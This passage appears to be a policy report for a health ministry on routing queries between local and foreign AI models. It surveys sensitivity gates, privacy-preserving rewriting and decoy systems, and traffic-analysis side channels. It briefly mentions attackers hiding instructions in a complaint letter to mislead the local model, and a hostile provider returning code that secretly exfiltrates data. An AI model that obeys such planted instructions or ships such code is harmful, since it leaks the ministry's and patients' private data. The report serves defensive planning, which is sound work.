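Companies replace their models often, and a router that learned the strengths of the old models may misjudge the new ones. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes a router that reads a short written description of each model. The researchers replaced the three models it chose most often, including GPT-5, with ones it hadn't seen. The router scored 54% without retraining, compared with about 61% for a version trained on the new set. An earlier system, *IRT-Router* (2025), predicted whether a new model would answer well and was right 67% of the time, while an older method did little better than chance. The ministry would therefore lose some accuracy after each change of model, and should retest the router before relying on it again.

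New subjects cause routers more trouble. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares routers on three kinds of task missing from their training. Two established routers averaged 45 and 52 points, while always using the largest model scored 64.5. The paper's own router scored 66, so routers don't always fail on new tasks. In *SeLMRoute* (2026), routers were less accurate on an unfamiliar set of questions, and less accurate still on a whole unfamiliar field, such as mathematics or programming.

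*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to routers that compare the meaning of texts. These routers assume that similar queries need the same model, which is unreliable on unseen tasks. For example, "Summarise this complaint" and "Decide whether this complaint is justified" look alike but may need very different models. The researchers got better results by running each query through part of a seven-billion-parameter language model and using the model's internal state in place of the usual embedding. A ministry could do this on its own server.

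Language is a further difficulty. About 81% of the conversations behind RouteLLM's training data were in English, and only 3.1% were in Chinese, the next most common language. The ranking of models can also change with the language. *Accuracy Is Speed* (2026) reports that the best model at finding facts in long English texts isn't necessarily the best in Japanese or Chinese. In *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA* (2026), one local model answered 80% of English finance questions correctly and a newer one only 57%, but the newer model did better in every other language tested.

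The gap between local and foreign models may also be wide in languages with less training data. On 100 finance questions in Hindi, the best local system in that study scored 79% and a frontier model scored 95%. Giving the local system better reference material in Hindi added only one point. A government that works in such a language has more to gain from the foreign model and less reason to trust a router trained on English.

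### Detecting what has to stay at home

Capability routers largely ignore personal data. Kassem and colleagues gave one of them 200 real chatbot prompts that contained personal details, including health records, visa applications and private emails. The router sent slightly more than half of them to the stronger of its two models. The researchers saw no cause for concern, but if the stronger model were abroad, the router would have sent those prompts out of the country.

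The gate therefore needs its own detector. Typical detectors look for known formats, such as identity numbers, and use small models to recognise names. According to *Data-Sensitivity-Tier Model Routing*, on the engineering blog tianpan.co, these detectors miss disguised identifiers and raise false alarms, and their fixed patterns go out of date. Detectors also have to consider combinations, since a name may be harmless alone but sensitive next to a diagnosis.

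*Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tests a related skill, in which language models must assign each query to a permitted subject or reject it as out of scope. Scores ranged from 8 to 96, and models with fewer than about two billion parameters were unusable. A 12-billion-parameter model came within half a point of the best, so a ministry could run such a gate on modest hardware. The models did worst at rejecting offensive language and harmless questions that were out of scope. The second weakness is worrying for a gate because a sensitive query can look just as ordinary.

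The ministry needs to know the miss rate precisely, and a score of 96 does not give it. In the earlier example, the ministry lost money even with a gate that missed only 2% of sensitive queries, while the stricter gate missed 0.4%. To be 95% confident that a gate misses less than 0.4%, testers need about 750 sensitive examples without a miss. A perfect result on 200 prompts would only show that the rate is below about 1.5%.

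Detection of official secrets is much harder to test than detection of personal data. Researchers can invent thousands of patients with fake identity numbers. But a plan to close a maternity ward may contain no identifiers, and it is sensitive only until the minister announces it. A detector can't recognise such a secret from the wording alone, so it needs a record of what the government has already published. A ministry could build a test from its own drafts, but it couldn't share the test with outside researchers until the drafts were no longer secret. Good results on personal data are therefore weak evidence that a gate protects unpublished policy.

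### Why the hardest queries may be the most sensitive

*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a health authority that has to divide scarce supplies between hospitals during an outbreak. The task is too hard for its local model, and the request itself suggests an emergency. The paper deals only with tasks beyond the local model's ability, so it can't show how often difficulty and sensitivity go together, but there are good reasons to expect that they do. A difficult plan usually needs more context, so the official attaches more files. A new crisis is hard, and often secret, because nobody has dealt with it before. Routine work, such as rewriting a standard leaflet, tends to be both easy and public.

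There are plenty of exceptions. Summarising a patient's complaint is easy but sensitive, while a hard statistical question about published data is safe to send. But even a moderate link between difficulty and sensitivity would matter. Suppose a router picks the hardest 2,000 of the ministry's 10,000 daily queries for the foreign model. If 5% of them were sensitive, the same share as in the ministry's queries overall, the gate would have to catch 100 a day. If 15% were, it would have to catch 300, and a gate that missed 2% would leak six a day instead of two.

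The link also means that benchmark results overstate what the ministry would gain. A router that recovers 60% of the gap on a benchmark can send any question to the strong model. The ministry's gate would block many of the queries where the foreign model helps most, so the ministry would recover less of the gap.

### Routing at every step of an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, opening files and writing a draft. A router can choose a model once, at the start, or choose again at each step. Feng and colleagues describe the second method. At each step, the router looks at the original query and everything that has happened since, then either calls another model or stops and assembles the answer. *Router-R1* (2025) works this way and can add new models using written descriptions of them. However, Feng and colleagues found that routing over several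 steps doesn't consistently beat choosing once, because the extra rounds often add cost and redundant information.

The ministry has to check every step for sensitivity anyway. Suppose an official asks an agent to draw up a timetable for vaccination clinics. The request is harmless, so the gate permits the foreign model. At the fourth step the agent opens the staff rota, which lists nurses on sick leave and the reasons. If the gate checked only the original request, the foreign model receives the nurses' medical details.

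tianpan.co recommends checking everything the agent retrieves and letting the sensitivity of the whole task go up but never down. Once the agent has read the rota, the rest of the work stays on the local model. The rule should also cover anything the agent writes from the rota, since "two nurses on the ward have tuberculosis" is no safer than the file it came from.

Long tasks give the gate more chances to fail. If it misses 2% of sensitive steps and a task has 20 of them, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%, assuming the errors are independent. But if every step involves the same file, the gate may catch all of the steps or miss all of them.

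### When the local model is down

tianpan.co describes how a fallback could undo the gate's correct decision in a hospital system. The self-hosted model restarts during an update, requests pile up and the router stops waiting. It then uses its fallback, a commercial cloud model meant for general queries. The patient's query gets a good answer, no alarm goes off and the monitoring screen stays green. The blog calls this the default in nearly every routing system that nobody designed to prevent it, but documents no actual case.

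An outage with a silent fallback could easily do more damage than the gate's ordinary mistakes. In the ministry's example, the original gate correctly keeps 490 sensitive queries at home each day, or about 61 an hour over an eight-hour day. A one-hour outage would therefore send as many sensitive queries abroad as the gate misses in six days.

Each sensitive query should have a fallback list that contains only machines the government controls. If none of them is working, the official gets an error message and waits. The delay is inconvenient and may be dangerous in a hospital, so the ministry should keep a second local model ready, even a weaker one. Engineers can test the arrangement by switching off the main model and watching where the queries go.

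### What the experiments can't show about government traffic

Benchmark questions have known answers, or at least a judge who picks the better of two answers. Much of a ministry's work has no known answer and no suitable judge. For example, there is no answer key for how to share out antivirals, and visitors to a public website would be poor judges of a benefit decision. Researchers also usually score each question separately, but government queries come in bursts. During an outbreak, hundreds of officials may ask about the same secret on the same morning, so if the gate fails to recognize that secret, it could cause hundreds of leaks.

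If the router keeps sending officials' work to a weaker model, some may reword their queries until it sends them to the stronger one, or use a private account on their phones. A test on stored questions can't measure this.

The hardest thing to measure is how much answer quality the ministry loses by keeping sensitive queries in the country. It would need the foreign model's answers to those queries, which it can't get without sending the queries abroad. Harmless queries are a poor substitute if the sensitive ones are harder or concern different subjects. The ministry could instead use old files that are no longer secret, such as a supply plan from a past outbreak that it has since published in full. But the published plan might be in the foreign model's training data, which would make the model's answer better than it would be for a new plan.

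## Experiments on asking a foreign model without revealing the question

The ministry's local model can rewrite a query, send the new version to the foreign model, and use the reply to finish the original job on the ministry's own server. This is a middle option between sending the original query abroad and keeping it at home. Researchers have built several systems of this kind since 2024. Most are meant to protect private users from cloud companies, but a ministry could use them the same way against a foreign provider. The simplest systems hide only names and numbers, while the most ambitious one also hides what the user is trying to do.

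### Removing private details

The ministry could start by keeping its documents on its own computers and sending the foreign model only a description of the job. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 system called Minions that works this way. The cloud model breaks the job into simple steps, and the local model carries them out on the long documents. This also saves money, but the description still reveals the job to the foreign model.

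The crudest way to protect private details in a query is to black them out. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, tested how much this worsens the answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini real queries from ChatGPT users, and an AI judge compared its answers with those the users had originally received. GPT-4o-mini's answer was at least as good 88% of the time with the full query, but only 77% of the time with the private details blacked out.

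In the PAPILLON system, a local model writes a new query without the private details, the foreign model answers it, and the local model combines that answer with the original query. The PUPA dataset, used to test the system, has 901 real exchanges about job and visa applications, money matters and quoted emails. On the 237 exchanges set aside for testing, the best version kept the quality of the answer 85.5% of the time and leaked 7.5% of the private details. The local model alone scored 81.5% on quality, so consulting the foreign model added only four points.

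Some of the new prompts did not match the user's request. When one user wanted an email rewritten, PAPILLON sent the foreign model a prompt about cheap means of transport. Results also depended on the local model. Mistral-Small leaked 27% of the details, partly because it was worse at recognising nationalities and company names than people's names. It also did less to protect details in text about people other than the user, which is a serious weakness for a ministry because nearly all its files are about other people.

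*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each private detail with a placeholder that shows its type. Suppose Alice has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. The foreign model receives only BALANCE and RENT, and replies with an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE, which Alice's own machine carries out. The local model only suggests which words to hide. An ordinary program makes the substitutions and keeps a list of them. Entries can be added to the list but never removed, so a later mistake by the local model can't expose a value that is already hidden.

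PAAC is for agents that work in many steps. The researchers tested it on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and on GAIA, a set of general research tasks. Under the strictest privacy setting, about 16% of the private details still reached the cloud in the two customer-service tests, and 20% in GAIA. The protection also lowered the agent's success rate from 90% to 59% in the shop test and from 58% to 32% in GAIA.

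One reason is that a model can't use information it learned about a place if the name is hidden. Yuan and colleagues give the example of travel planning, which fails unless the agent has tools such as maps and flight searches. If the ministry replaces its hospitals' names with codes, the foreign model can't account for one of them being on an island. An official would have to add the ferry timetable as a separate condition.

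Placeholders also reveal their types by design, so a provider that sees BALANCE and RENT can tell that somebody is paying rent. The remaining words can identify people too. In an example from *PRISM*, the name Bob has been removed from a note about the owner of a black dog, but a second note mentions the same dog. A reader can connect the two notes and learn which day the owner puts out the rubbish.

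### Splitting and paraphrasing the query

A long query often mixes private and harmless requests. For example, an official may ask for a summary of a complaint and, in the same message, for the legal deadline for answering it. Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *P2Skill*, have the local model split such a query into parts and mark each part that contains personal data. Their software then follows a three-way rule:

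1. If a part has no personal data, the foreign model receives it unchanged.
2. If it has personal data, the local model paraphrases it, and the paraphrase goes abroad if a pattern check finds no identifiers in it.
3. If the paraphrase fails the check, the local model answers that part itself.

The local model also keeps a marked part if it judges that it can answer that part itself, or if the part contains many identifiers. At the end, it combines the answers and restores the real names.

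Ryu and colleagues ran their system and several others on 600 of PUPA's real queries, with GPT-4o as the cloud model. In the table below, "quality kept" is the share of answers that an AI judge rated no worse than GPT-4o's answer to the full query. The local models are versions of Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2 small enough to run on a laptop.

| Method | Identifiers sent out, Gemma 4 | Quality kept, Gemma 4 | Identifiers sent out, Llama 3.2 | Quality kept, Llama 3.2 |
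|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 0% | 87.7% | 0% | 65.7% |
| P2Skill | 15.6% | 69.0% | 28.3% | 60.2% |
| PAPILLON | 78.8% | 87.0% | 26.3% | 24.2% |
| PRISM | 28.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| Detector with placeholders (no local model) | 22.8% | 45.2% | 22.8% | 45.2% |

The local model alone did better than P2Skill on both measures, and the same was true with a third local model. Ryu and colleagues did not select queries that were too hard for the local models, so many of the users probably did not need a stronger one. Even so, the result is another reason to use a cascade and rewrite only the queries where the local model fails.

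How much PAPILLON leaks depends heavily on the local model. It leaked 7.5% of private details in the original test, which used a local model with eight billion parameters, but 26% to 79% with the smaller models here. On *PRISM*'s 160 test prompts, P2Skill leaked none of the identifiers with Gemma 4 but 66% with Llama 3.2. Every patient's name that it leaked with Llama 3.2 was in a part that the local model had wrongly marked as free of personal data. The pattern check would not have helped, because it didn't recognise any of the identifiers in those prompts.

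The researchers also tried a version that never paraphrases and acts only as a sensitivity gate. If any part of a query contains personal data, the whole query goes to the local model. Otherwise, it goes to the foreign model unchanged. With both local models they tried, this version got a better combined score for privacy and quality than the full system. For ordinary office queries, a ministry may therefore gain more from improving the gate than from paraphrasing.

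### Adding noise to names and numbers

PRISM sends low-risk prompts to a cloud model and high-risk ones to a local model. For those in between, it replaces some of the private details with false ones. The cloud model writes a short outline of an answer from the altered prompt, and the local model uses the original prompt to turn the outline into a full answer.

The software decides at random whether to replace a detail. If there are *K* possible values, it keeps the true one with probability

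e^ε / (e^ε + *K* − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others. Epsilon is the privacy measure from differential privacy, so a smaller epsilon means more replacements. With ten possible hospitals and an epsilon of 2, the true name goes abroad 45% of the time. The provider can't be sure that any particular name is real, which is what the mathematical guarantee promises, but it often sees the right one. PRISM does this twice for each detail, first for its category (such as person or place) and then for its value.

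*PRISM* tests its method on 160 partly invented prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. An AI judge gave the method's answers 6.88 out of 10, compared with 8.14 for the cloud model alone and 5.09 for the local one. The paper proves the guarantee for each altered detail but doesn't measure how many details reach the cloud. When Ryu and colleagues ran the official code on the same prompts, 63% of the identifiers did.

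PRISM would be a poor fit for a ministry because it marks details for protection only if the prompt contains a person's name or a word such as "I". It does so for "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not for "Which country is Tokyo located in?" That rule is sensible for personal travel questions, but a ministry might write "Propose a split of antivirals among these hospitals". This prompt names no person and has no word such as "I", so PRISM would send the hospitals' names unaltered.

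Noise can also produce wrong answers that look right. Yuan and colleagues changed Alice's balance to 1,500 dollars and her rent to 980. The cloud model subtracted the rent from the balance and answered 520, but the correct answer was 234. Software that only swaps the original values back in can't correct that result. A supply plan based on false stock levels would have the same problem, and the error would be harder to notice.

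### Hiding the real question among decoys

None of these methods does much to hide task intent. A decoy system is meant to hide it by sending the real question along with several false ones. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a smart-home assistant with a decoy component called PrivShield. If a user asks for the television at nine and for locked doors and a comfortable bedroom at ten, the provider can infer when she goes to bed. PrivShield therefore removes personal details from each command and mixes it with unrelated commands that the local model has made up. The cloud model answers them all, and the assistant keeps only the answer to the real command. The assistant consults the cloud model only after the user has rejected the local model's plan and given permission.

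*GS-Chaff* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the decoys resemble the real question. A small local model first makes the question vaguer, so that "cholera" might become "a waterborne disease". It then writes equally vague decoys in a similar style. It also chooses how many questions to send, from one to ten, based on how sensitive the real one is.

GS-Chaff lowered GPT-4o's scores only slightly, from 87% to 86.5% on medical exam questions and from 85% to 84.5% on a set of legal questions. To test privacy, two AI agents tried to pick out the real question in each batch of legal questions, knowing that there was exactly one, and a third agent settled their disagreements. The agents found it 22.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% by chance. Privacy was much worse, at 65%, when fixed rules replaced names and other details without decoys.

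Another table in the paper conflicts with this result. It gives a "protection rate" of about 90% on the same legal questions, which by the paper's definition means the attackers found the real question only about 10% of the time. They can't be that much worse than chance, so the direct figure of 22.5% is the one to use.

Even so, a one-in-five chance may be too high for a ministry. The provider still reads the real question, and if it concerns an unannounced shortage, the provider may act without being certain that the question is real. The decoys also have to be believable for the customer. A question about mortgage law from a health ministry's account would obviously be a decoy. Zhou and colleagues didn't test what happens when a provider links questions from many sessions, where recurring subjects would probably be the real ones.

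### Disguising the task itself

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues presented PriCon, which doesn't send the real question. Their main example is a health authority with too few supplies for its hospitals. Its request suggests an emergency even with the names and numbers removed.

Wang and colleagues divide task intent into context and operation. The context is the real-world setting, here a health ministry, its hospitals and their shortages. The operation is the calculation or decision the user wants, here how to divide a limited stock so that the shortages do the least harm. A government may need to hide only one of them. During a publicly known epidemic, for example, the ministry may want to hide only how it ranks its hospitals.

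PriCon works in three steps, the first of which is to rewrite the task. The local model describes the problem in neutral mathematical terms, with "demand groups" in place of hospitals and "resource types" in place of medicines. It then invents a new story with the same structure, in which a data centre must divide its AI chips among several training jobs. The list of which job stands for which hospital stays on the local system. Before the text goes to the foreign model, a local reviewer checks that it contains no sensitive values, that nobody could easily guess the real task from it, and that the ministry will be able to translate the answer back.

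In the second step, the foreign model receives only a question about chips and replies with a method, written as a series of steps or as computer code. In the third step, the local model translates the method back, fills in the real numbers, runs it and checks the result. If it gets stuck, it can send the foreign model another question, but only about the chips.

This disguise hides the context, but the query still reveals that somebody is dividing up a scarce resource. To hide the operation as well, PriCon looks for a different kind of problem with the same solution. Here it uses the problem of finding the shortest route through a network. Each stage of the route stands for a hospital, and each stopping point stands for the number of boxes handed out so far. Moving from 0 to 6 in the first stage means giving six boxes to the first hospital. The length of the move is the harm done by that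 hospital's remaining shortage, multiplied by the hospital's priority. The shortest route therefore gives the best way to share out the boxes. PriCon then presents the route problem as one about sending data through a communication network.

Suppose three hospitals ask for 8, 5 and 7 boxes, their priorities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the ministry has ten boxes. In the paper's example, the cheapest route goes from 0 to 6, then to 8, then to 10, so the hospitals get 6, 2 and 2. The paper doesn't say how it measured harm, but the answer is correct if harm grows with the square of the shortage. The ministry then has to minimise

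0.5(8 − *a*)² + 0.3(5 − *b*)² + 0.2(7 − *c*)²

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the boxes for each hospital and add up to ten at most. Giving them 6, 2 and 2 makes the total 9.7. If the first hospital got all eight boxes it asked for and the second got the other two, the total would be 12.5.

The foreign model never sees these numbers, and the foreign company supplies only a method of calculation. The ministry decides how much each hospital's shortage matters, which reduces the risk of a value conflict.

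### How well the disguise worked

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks of ten kinds, including budget allocation, financial modelling, logic puzzles and programming. They kept only tasks that three weaker models had all failed to solve unaided. Each of the three then acted as the local model, with the stronger DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the foreign one. Afterwards, DeepSeek-V4 Pro tried to guess the real context and operation from everything it had received. The table gives ranges across the three local models.

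| What the foreign model received | Context guessed first time | Operation guessed first time | Rounds of consultation | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original task | 94–98% | 95–99% | 1 | 0.49–0.65 |
| The task without sensitive values | 93–96% | 95–99% | 1 | 0.34–0.39 |
| The task with 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 7.8–9.0 | 2.5–2.9 |
| The task with 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 36–40 | 11–13 |
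| A disguise for the context only | 0% | 31–59% | 5.6–7.1 | About 2.0 |
| A disguise for both | 0% | 0% | 6.6–7.2 | 2.3–2.5 |

Removing names and numbers barely affected whether the foreign model could guess the task. Adding decoys with Huang and colleagues' method helped much more. But with 20 decoys, the foreign model still identified the operation in 46% to 68% of cases when it had five guesses instead of one. With the full disguise, it almost never succeeded, even with five guesses.

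A ministry that wants to hide its method as well as the emergency therefore needs to disguise both the operation and the context, because the context gives clues to the operation. When PriCon hid only the operation, the foreign model's first guess at it was still correct in 2% or 3% of cases.

Disguising a question takes about four or five times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) as asking it directly, and about seven rounds instead of one. PriCon can reduce this overhead by storing successful disguises and reusing them for similar problems, which cut the number of rounds by up to 80% on some demanding tasks. Reuse made things worse when the old problem was not similar enough.

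The tests are less informative about quality. Every method in the table, including asking directly, solved 100% of the tasks, so the disguise did no harm on them. But these tasks were too easy for the foreign model, and the results don't establish whether the disguise would do harm on harder ones.

### What could go wrong

PriCon needs a local model that is weak enough to need help but good enough to disguise the problem and translate the answer back. Turning a supply plan into a cheapest-route problem is already much of the difficult work, since computers have solved such problems by standard methods for decades. The paper's other worked example, which turns a logic puzzle into a plan for cooking a meal, has the same weakness. The local side has to remove every combination that breaks the puzzle's rules, which leaves the foreign model with a routine search.

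One of the three "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, so a ministry couldn't install it on its own machines. The results with the other two were just as good, but a ministry should repeat the test with the model it has. The results for PAPILLON and P2Skill show how badly a rewriting system can perform when its local model changes.

All these systems depend on the government's own machines being secure. An attacker who controls the local model, or the list that links chips to hospitals, can read the original task. Outsiders can also get instructions into the system, for example by hiding them in a letter of complaint. PAAC gives some protection against this. Its program keeps hiding every value from the original query even if a later document misleads the local model, but this protection doesn't cover a name that first appears in the letter.

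PriCon also assumes that the provider reads what it receives but otherwise behaves honestly. A hostile provider could have the foreign model reply with code that secretly sends data abroad. If the ministry ran that code on a machine that holds its real data, the disguise would not protect it. The ministry should run such code on a machine without a network connection and try it on invented numbers first.

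A real provider also knows who its customer is, whereas DeepSeek-V4 Pro had only the text of the consultation in the experiment. The provider could see that the account belongs to a health ministry and might wonder why the ministry needs to route data through a network. If it knew that the ministry used PriCon, it could look for health problems with the same mathematical structure. The guessing rate would then probably be higher than zero, but only a test could show how much higher. The timing of the requests could also give clues.

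Follow-up questions can also leak private details. When Yuan and colleagues ran PRISM on the GAIA tasks, it leaked 27% of the private details on average as a fixed sequence of steps, and 50% when it could go back to the cloud model repeatedly. PriCon sends every follow-up question through the same local review as the first, and its guessing rates cover the whole conversation. But the local model has a limited number of attempts to produce a disguise that passes. If it runs out, the task should stay local. Sending the best failed attempt instead would repeat the mistake of the hospital fallback that passes a patient's query to the cloud.

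### Which of the ministry's tasks could be recast

The supply plan is the best candidate because its quantities, limits and clear aim let it keep its structure when hospitals are rewritten as training jobs. Officials still have to put everything that matters into numbers, including the island hospital's ferry. They also can't disguise questions of fact. Wang and colleagues say PriCon is less suitable for questions such as what a medicine does, because the answer depends on the thing the user wants to hide. If the ministry needs to know which patients benefit most from an antiviral, it should check its own reference material.

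Part of the benefit decision can be recast. The rules for entitlement are usually public, so the ministry can send them undisguised to the foreign model, which turns them into a checklist or program with placeholders for income and household size. The ministry then applies it in-house to the applicant's real details. This doesn't work for matters of judgement, such as whether someone's back pain makes her unable to work. The foreign model would need her medical history to help with that, and any change of story would lose the details that decide the case.

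A complaint can't be recast for the foreign model to summarise, because if the local model changes the story, the summary won't match the original letter. Removing the names helps a little, but a detailed account of a botched operation may still identify the patient. The local model should summarise complaints itself, even if its summaries are slightly worse.

The leaflet can't be recast either, because a translator needs the actual words. Most leaflets are public and can go abroad as they are. If a leaflet about cholera hasn't been announced yet, the ministry could send it with old leaflets about measles, malaria and flu, all for translation into the same languages. The old leaflets would be convincing decoys because a health ministry does publish such things. But if the local model translates well enough, it is safer to use that and send nothing abroad.

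### Tests on official documents

None of the seven papers behind these systems tested them on real official documents. The closest material is PUPA, a set of queries that real people typed into a chatbot. It includes visa applications and a request for help with an email to Russia's education ministry, so it shows what people write to governments, but not what officials write to each other. The other tests used exam questions, smart-home commands, simulated customers and tasks that researchers put together.

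This gap may not matter much for personal data, since a name in a government file looks like a name anywhere else. It matters more for task intent, because the secret in an official document is often a policy, and whether somebody can guess it depends on that week's news. A ministry could test this by having PriCon disguise an old supply plan, then giving the whole conversation to analysts who know that the customer is a health ministry and have newspapers from the month the plan was written.

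## What can be learned from encrypted traffic and from many queries together

Even when a query's text contains nothing sensitive, an internet company or a foreign intelligence agency can watch the encrypted connection that carries it from the ministry to its provider. The provider can also read the ministry's queries together. Both the provider and anyone watching the connection can notice when the queries stop.

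### How an encrypted answer gives away its topic

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The usual web encryption hides the letters in each packet but not how many there are, because it adds a fixed amount to the length of the original text. An eavesdropper can subtract that amount to find the length of each piece. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "severability", which DeepSeek's software splits into pieces of five and seven letters. Timing gives further clues, since some models produce several easy tokens at once and then pause.

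Nobody could work out a word from the numbers five and seven alone, but a long answer produces hundreds of such numbers, and answers on the same subject tend to have similar patterns. The eavesdropper can ask the same chatbot thousands of questions on known subjects, record the traffic and train a program to recognise each subject without decrypting anything.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals a conversation's topic. They asked each of 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating every question 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations by packet size and timing. They scored each program on how many of these conversations it caught and how many of its alarms were correct. Guessing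 would score about 50%. The best program scored above 97% on 17 of the models and 71% on the most resistant one, from Amazon.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For the same 17 models, the program could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That estimate is less reliable than it sounds. For four models, the share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the program is set to catch half the targets. One false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test questions would produce exactly that drop, so "no false alarms" probably means none in about 2,300. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the study, also warns that these figures are projections from limited data.

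A ministry is an easier target than one person in a crowd, though, because the eavesdropper can watch only its connection and count alarms over a whole day. Suppose the program catches 20% of conversations about cholera and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the ministry sends 9,000 queries abroad on a normal day, the eavesdropper gets about nine alarms. If officials then ask 200 more questions about cholera, each individually harmless, the number rises to nearly 50, and the eavesdropper can guess that something has happened without knowing which alarms are correct.

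### What the providers fixed

McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI added defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, and several never replied. The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Cost |
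|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: adding random text of varying length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batching: sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Injection: sending fake packets among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft considers the risk that remains after padding too small to matter in practice. This is plausible for a rare topic in a large crowd. Without padding, the program scored about 93% on one version of GPT-4o-mini, but in the one-in-10,000 projection, only about 2% of its alarms were correct when it tried to catch a tenth of the targets. The argument is weaker for a ministry, where the eavesdropper can look for a change in the daily count.

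The ministry should also check that padding is turned on in its own settings. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, padding is on by default, but a customer can turn it off to save bandwidth.

Padding may also cover only part of the route. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI and Google run themselves. If a ministry builds its own chat window on a provider's model, the provider's padding ends at the ministry's server, which then streams the answer to the official token by token. On a GPT-4o chatbot built this way, the researchers' program picked the right topic from ten medical topics 92% of the time, compared with 73% on the direct connection to OpenAI.

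Local models have the same weakness. The program was right 92% of the time on an open-weight model that the researchers ran themselves, even with padding between the model and the chat window. A clinic that reaches the ministry's local model over the public internet could therefore reveal what its staff are asking about, even though no query goes to a foreign company.

Recovering the text is harder than recognising the topic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes padding and batching as largely effective against existing methods of reconstructing conversations. Zhang and colleagues got further with a method in which a language model guesses a conversation, the guess is sent to the same chatbot, and it is kept if the traffic looks similar. They report recovering an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. However, their medical questions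 followed a fixed form, in which the user lists symptoms and asks which disease on a list fits best. An official's questions would probably be harder to reconstruct.

### Later tests on models and agents

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests on 60,000 conversations with ten open-weight models. A program identified the model 97.7% of the time. From the traffic of the answer alone, it identified which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

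They also recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. The program identified the task about 85% of the time from the whole team's traffic, and between 67% and 78% of the time from a single agent's. Agents may be easy to recognise because they plan, look things up and review in a characteristic rhythm. PriCon, the system that disguises a supply plan as a question about computer chips, could have a similar weakness, though nobody has tested this. Its text would look like a conversation about chips, but its seven or so rounds might form a recognisable pattern.

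Rewording the prompts reduced the program's accuracy at identifying the model from 93% to 70%, so this helped but didn't solve the problem. These were laboratory results on a server without padding, and the program only had to choose from a list of known answers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that an eavesdropper needs access to the route and a separately trained program for each provider and agent, and gets only a probability. These difficulties would deter a casual thief more than a foreign intelligence agency.

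### What the router's choices reveal

A router's choices of model can reveal a topic to someone who sees neither the text nor the traffic. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* measures this on 1.7 million real chatbot requests. Many gateways, the programs that pass queries to models, record who asked and which model answered. At least six of the eleven systems surveyed can keep this record even if the administrator has turned off text storage.

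RouteLLM sent medical requests to its stronger model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. Suppose one person often asks medical questions and another never does. An observer who knew how many of each person's first twenty requests went to the stronger model, which could be learned from a bill, would correctly identify who asks medical questions 71% of the time. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%. These medical results are rough because the AI judge that labelled the requests failed the study's own accuracy check.

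A sensitivity gate reveals more than these routers do, because "kept at home" in its log practically means "sensitive". The ministry needs that log as its routing record, so it should store the log on its own machines and restrict who can read it. This requires care with some commercial gateways. In organisations that use OpenRouter, for example, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests.

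The foreign provider never sees the queries that stay in the country, but it can notice a fall in the traffic it does receive. Suppose the ministry normally sends about 9,130 queries abroad each day, with a standard deviation of 200. An outbreak begins, staff drop their routine work to plan for it, and the gate keeps the planning queries in the country. If foreign traffic falls by 1,500 queries, the drop is 7.5 standard deviations, far outside the normal range. A public holiday could cause the same fall, but the provider could check the date to rule that out. This is an inference, because no published study has measured whether such a fall reveals a government's secrets.

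In *Double Trouble* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Zackery Fox and Ryan Wilson describe studying the US tax agency through the download logs of the SEC, which publishes companies' accounts. The logs recorded each visitor's network address and the company whose files they opened. Fox and Wilson found that the tax agency downloaded more of a company's files after the company corrected its past accounts, and more still if the correction involved fraud. The comparison is partial because these logs identified the company, whereas a provider that saw a fall in traffic would need other clues to work out the subject.

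### Putting harmless queries together

Queries sent abroad can also reveal a secret together that no single query contains. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks for AI agents, about four-fifths of which require combining a company's private files with web searches. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth in online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market in 2020. It then finds the answer, 15%, in a private file and uses that number in a search about something else. Someone who sees all three searches can guess that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

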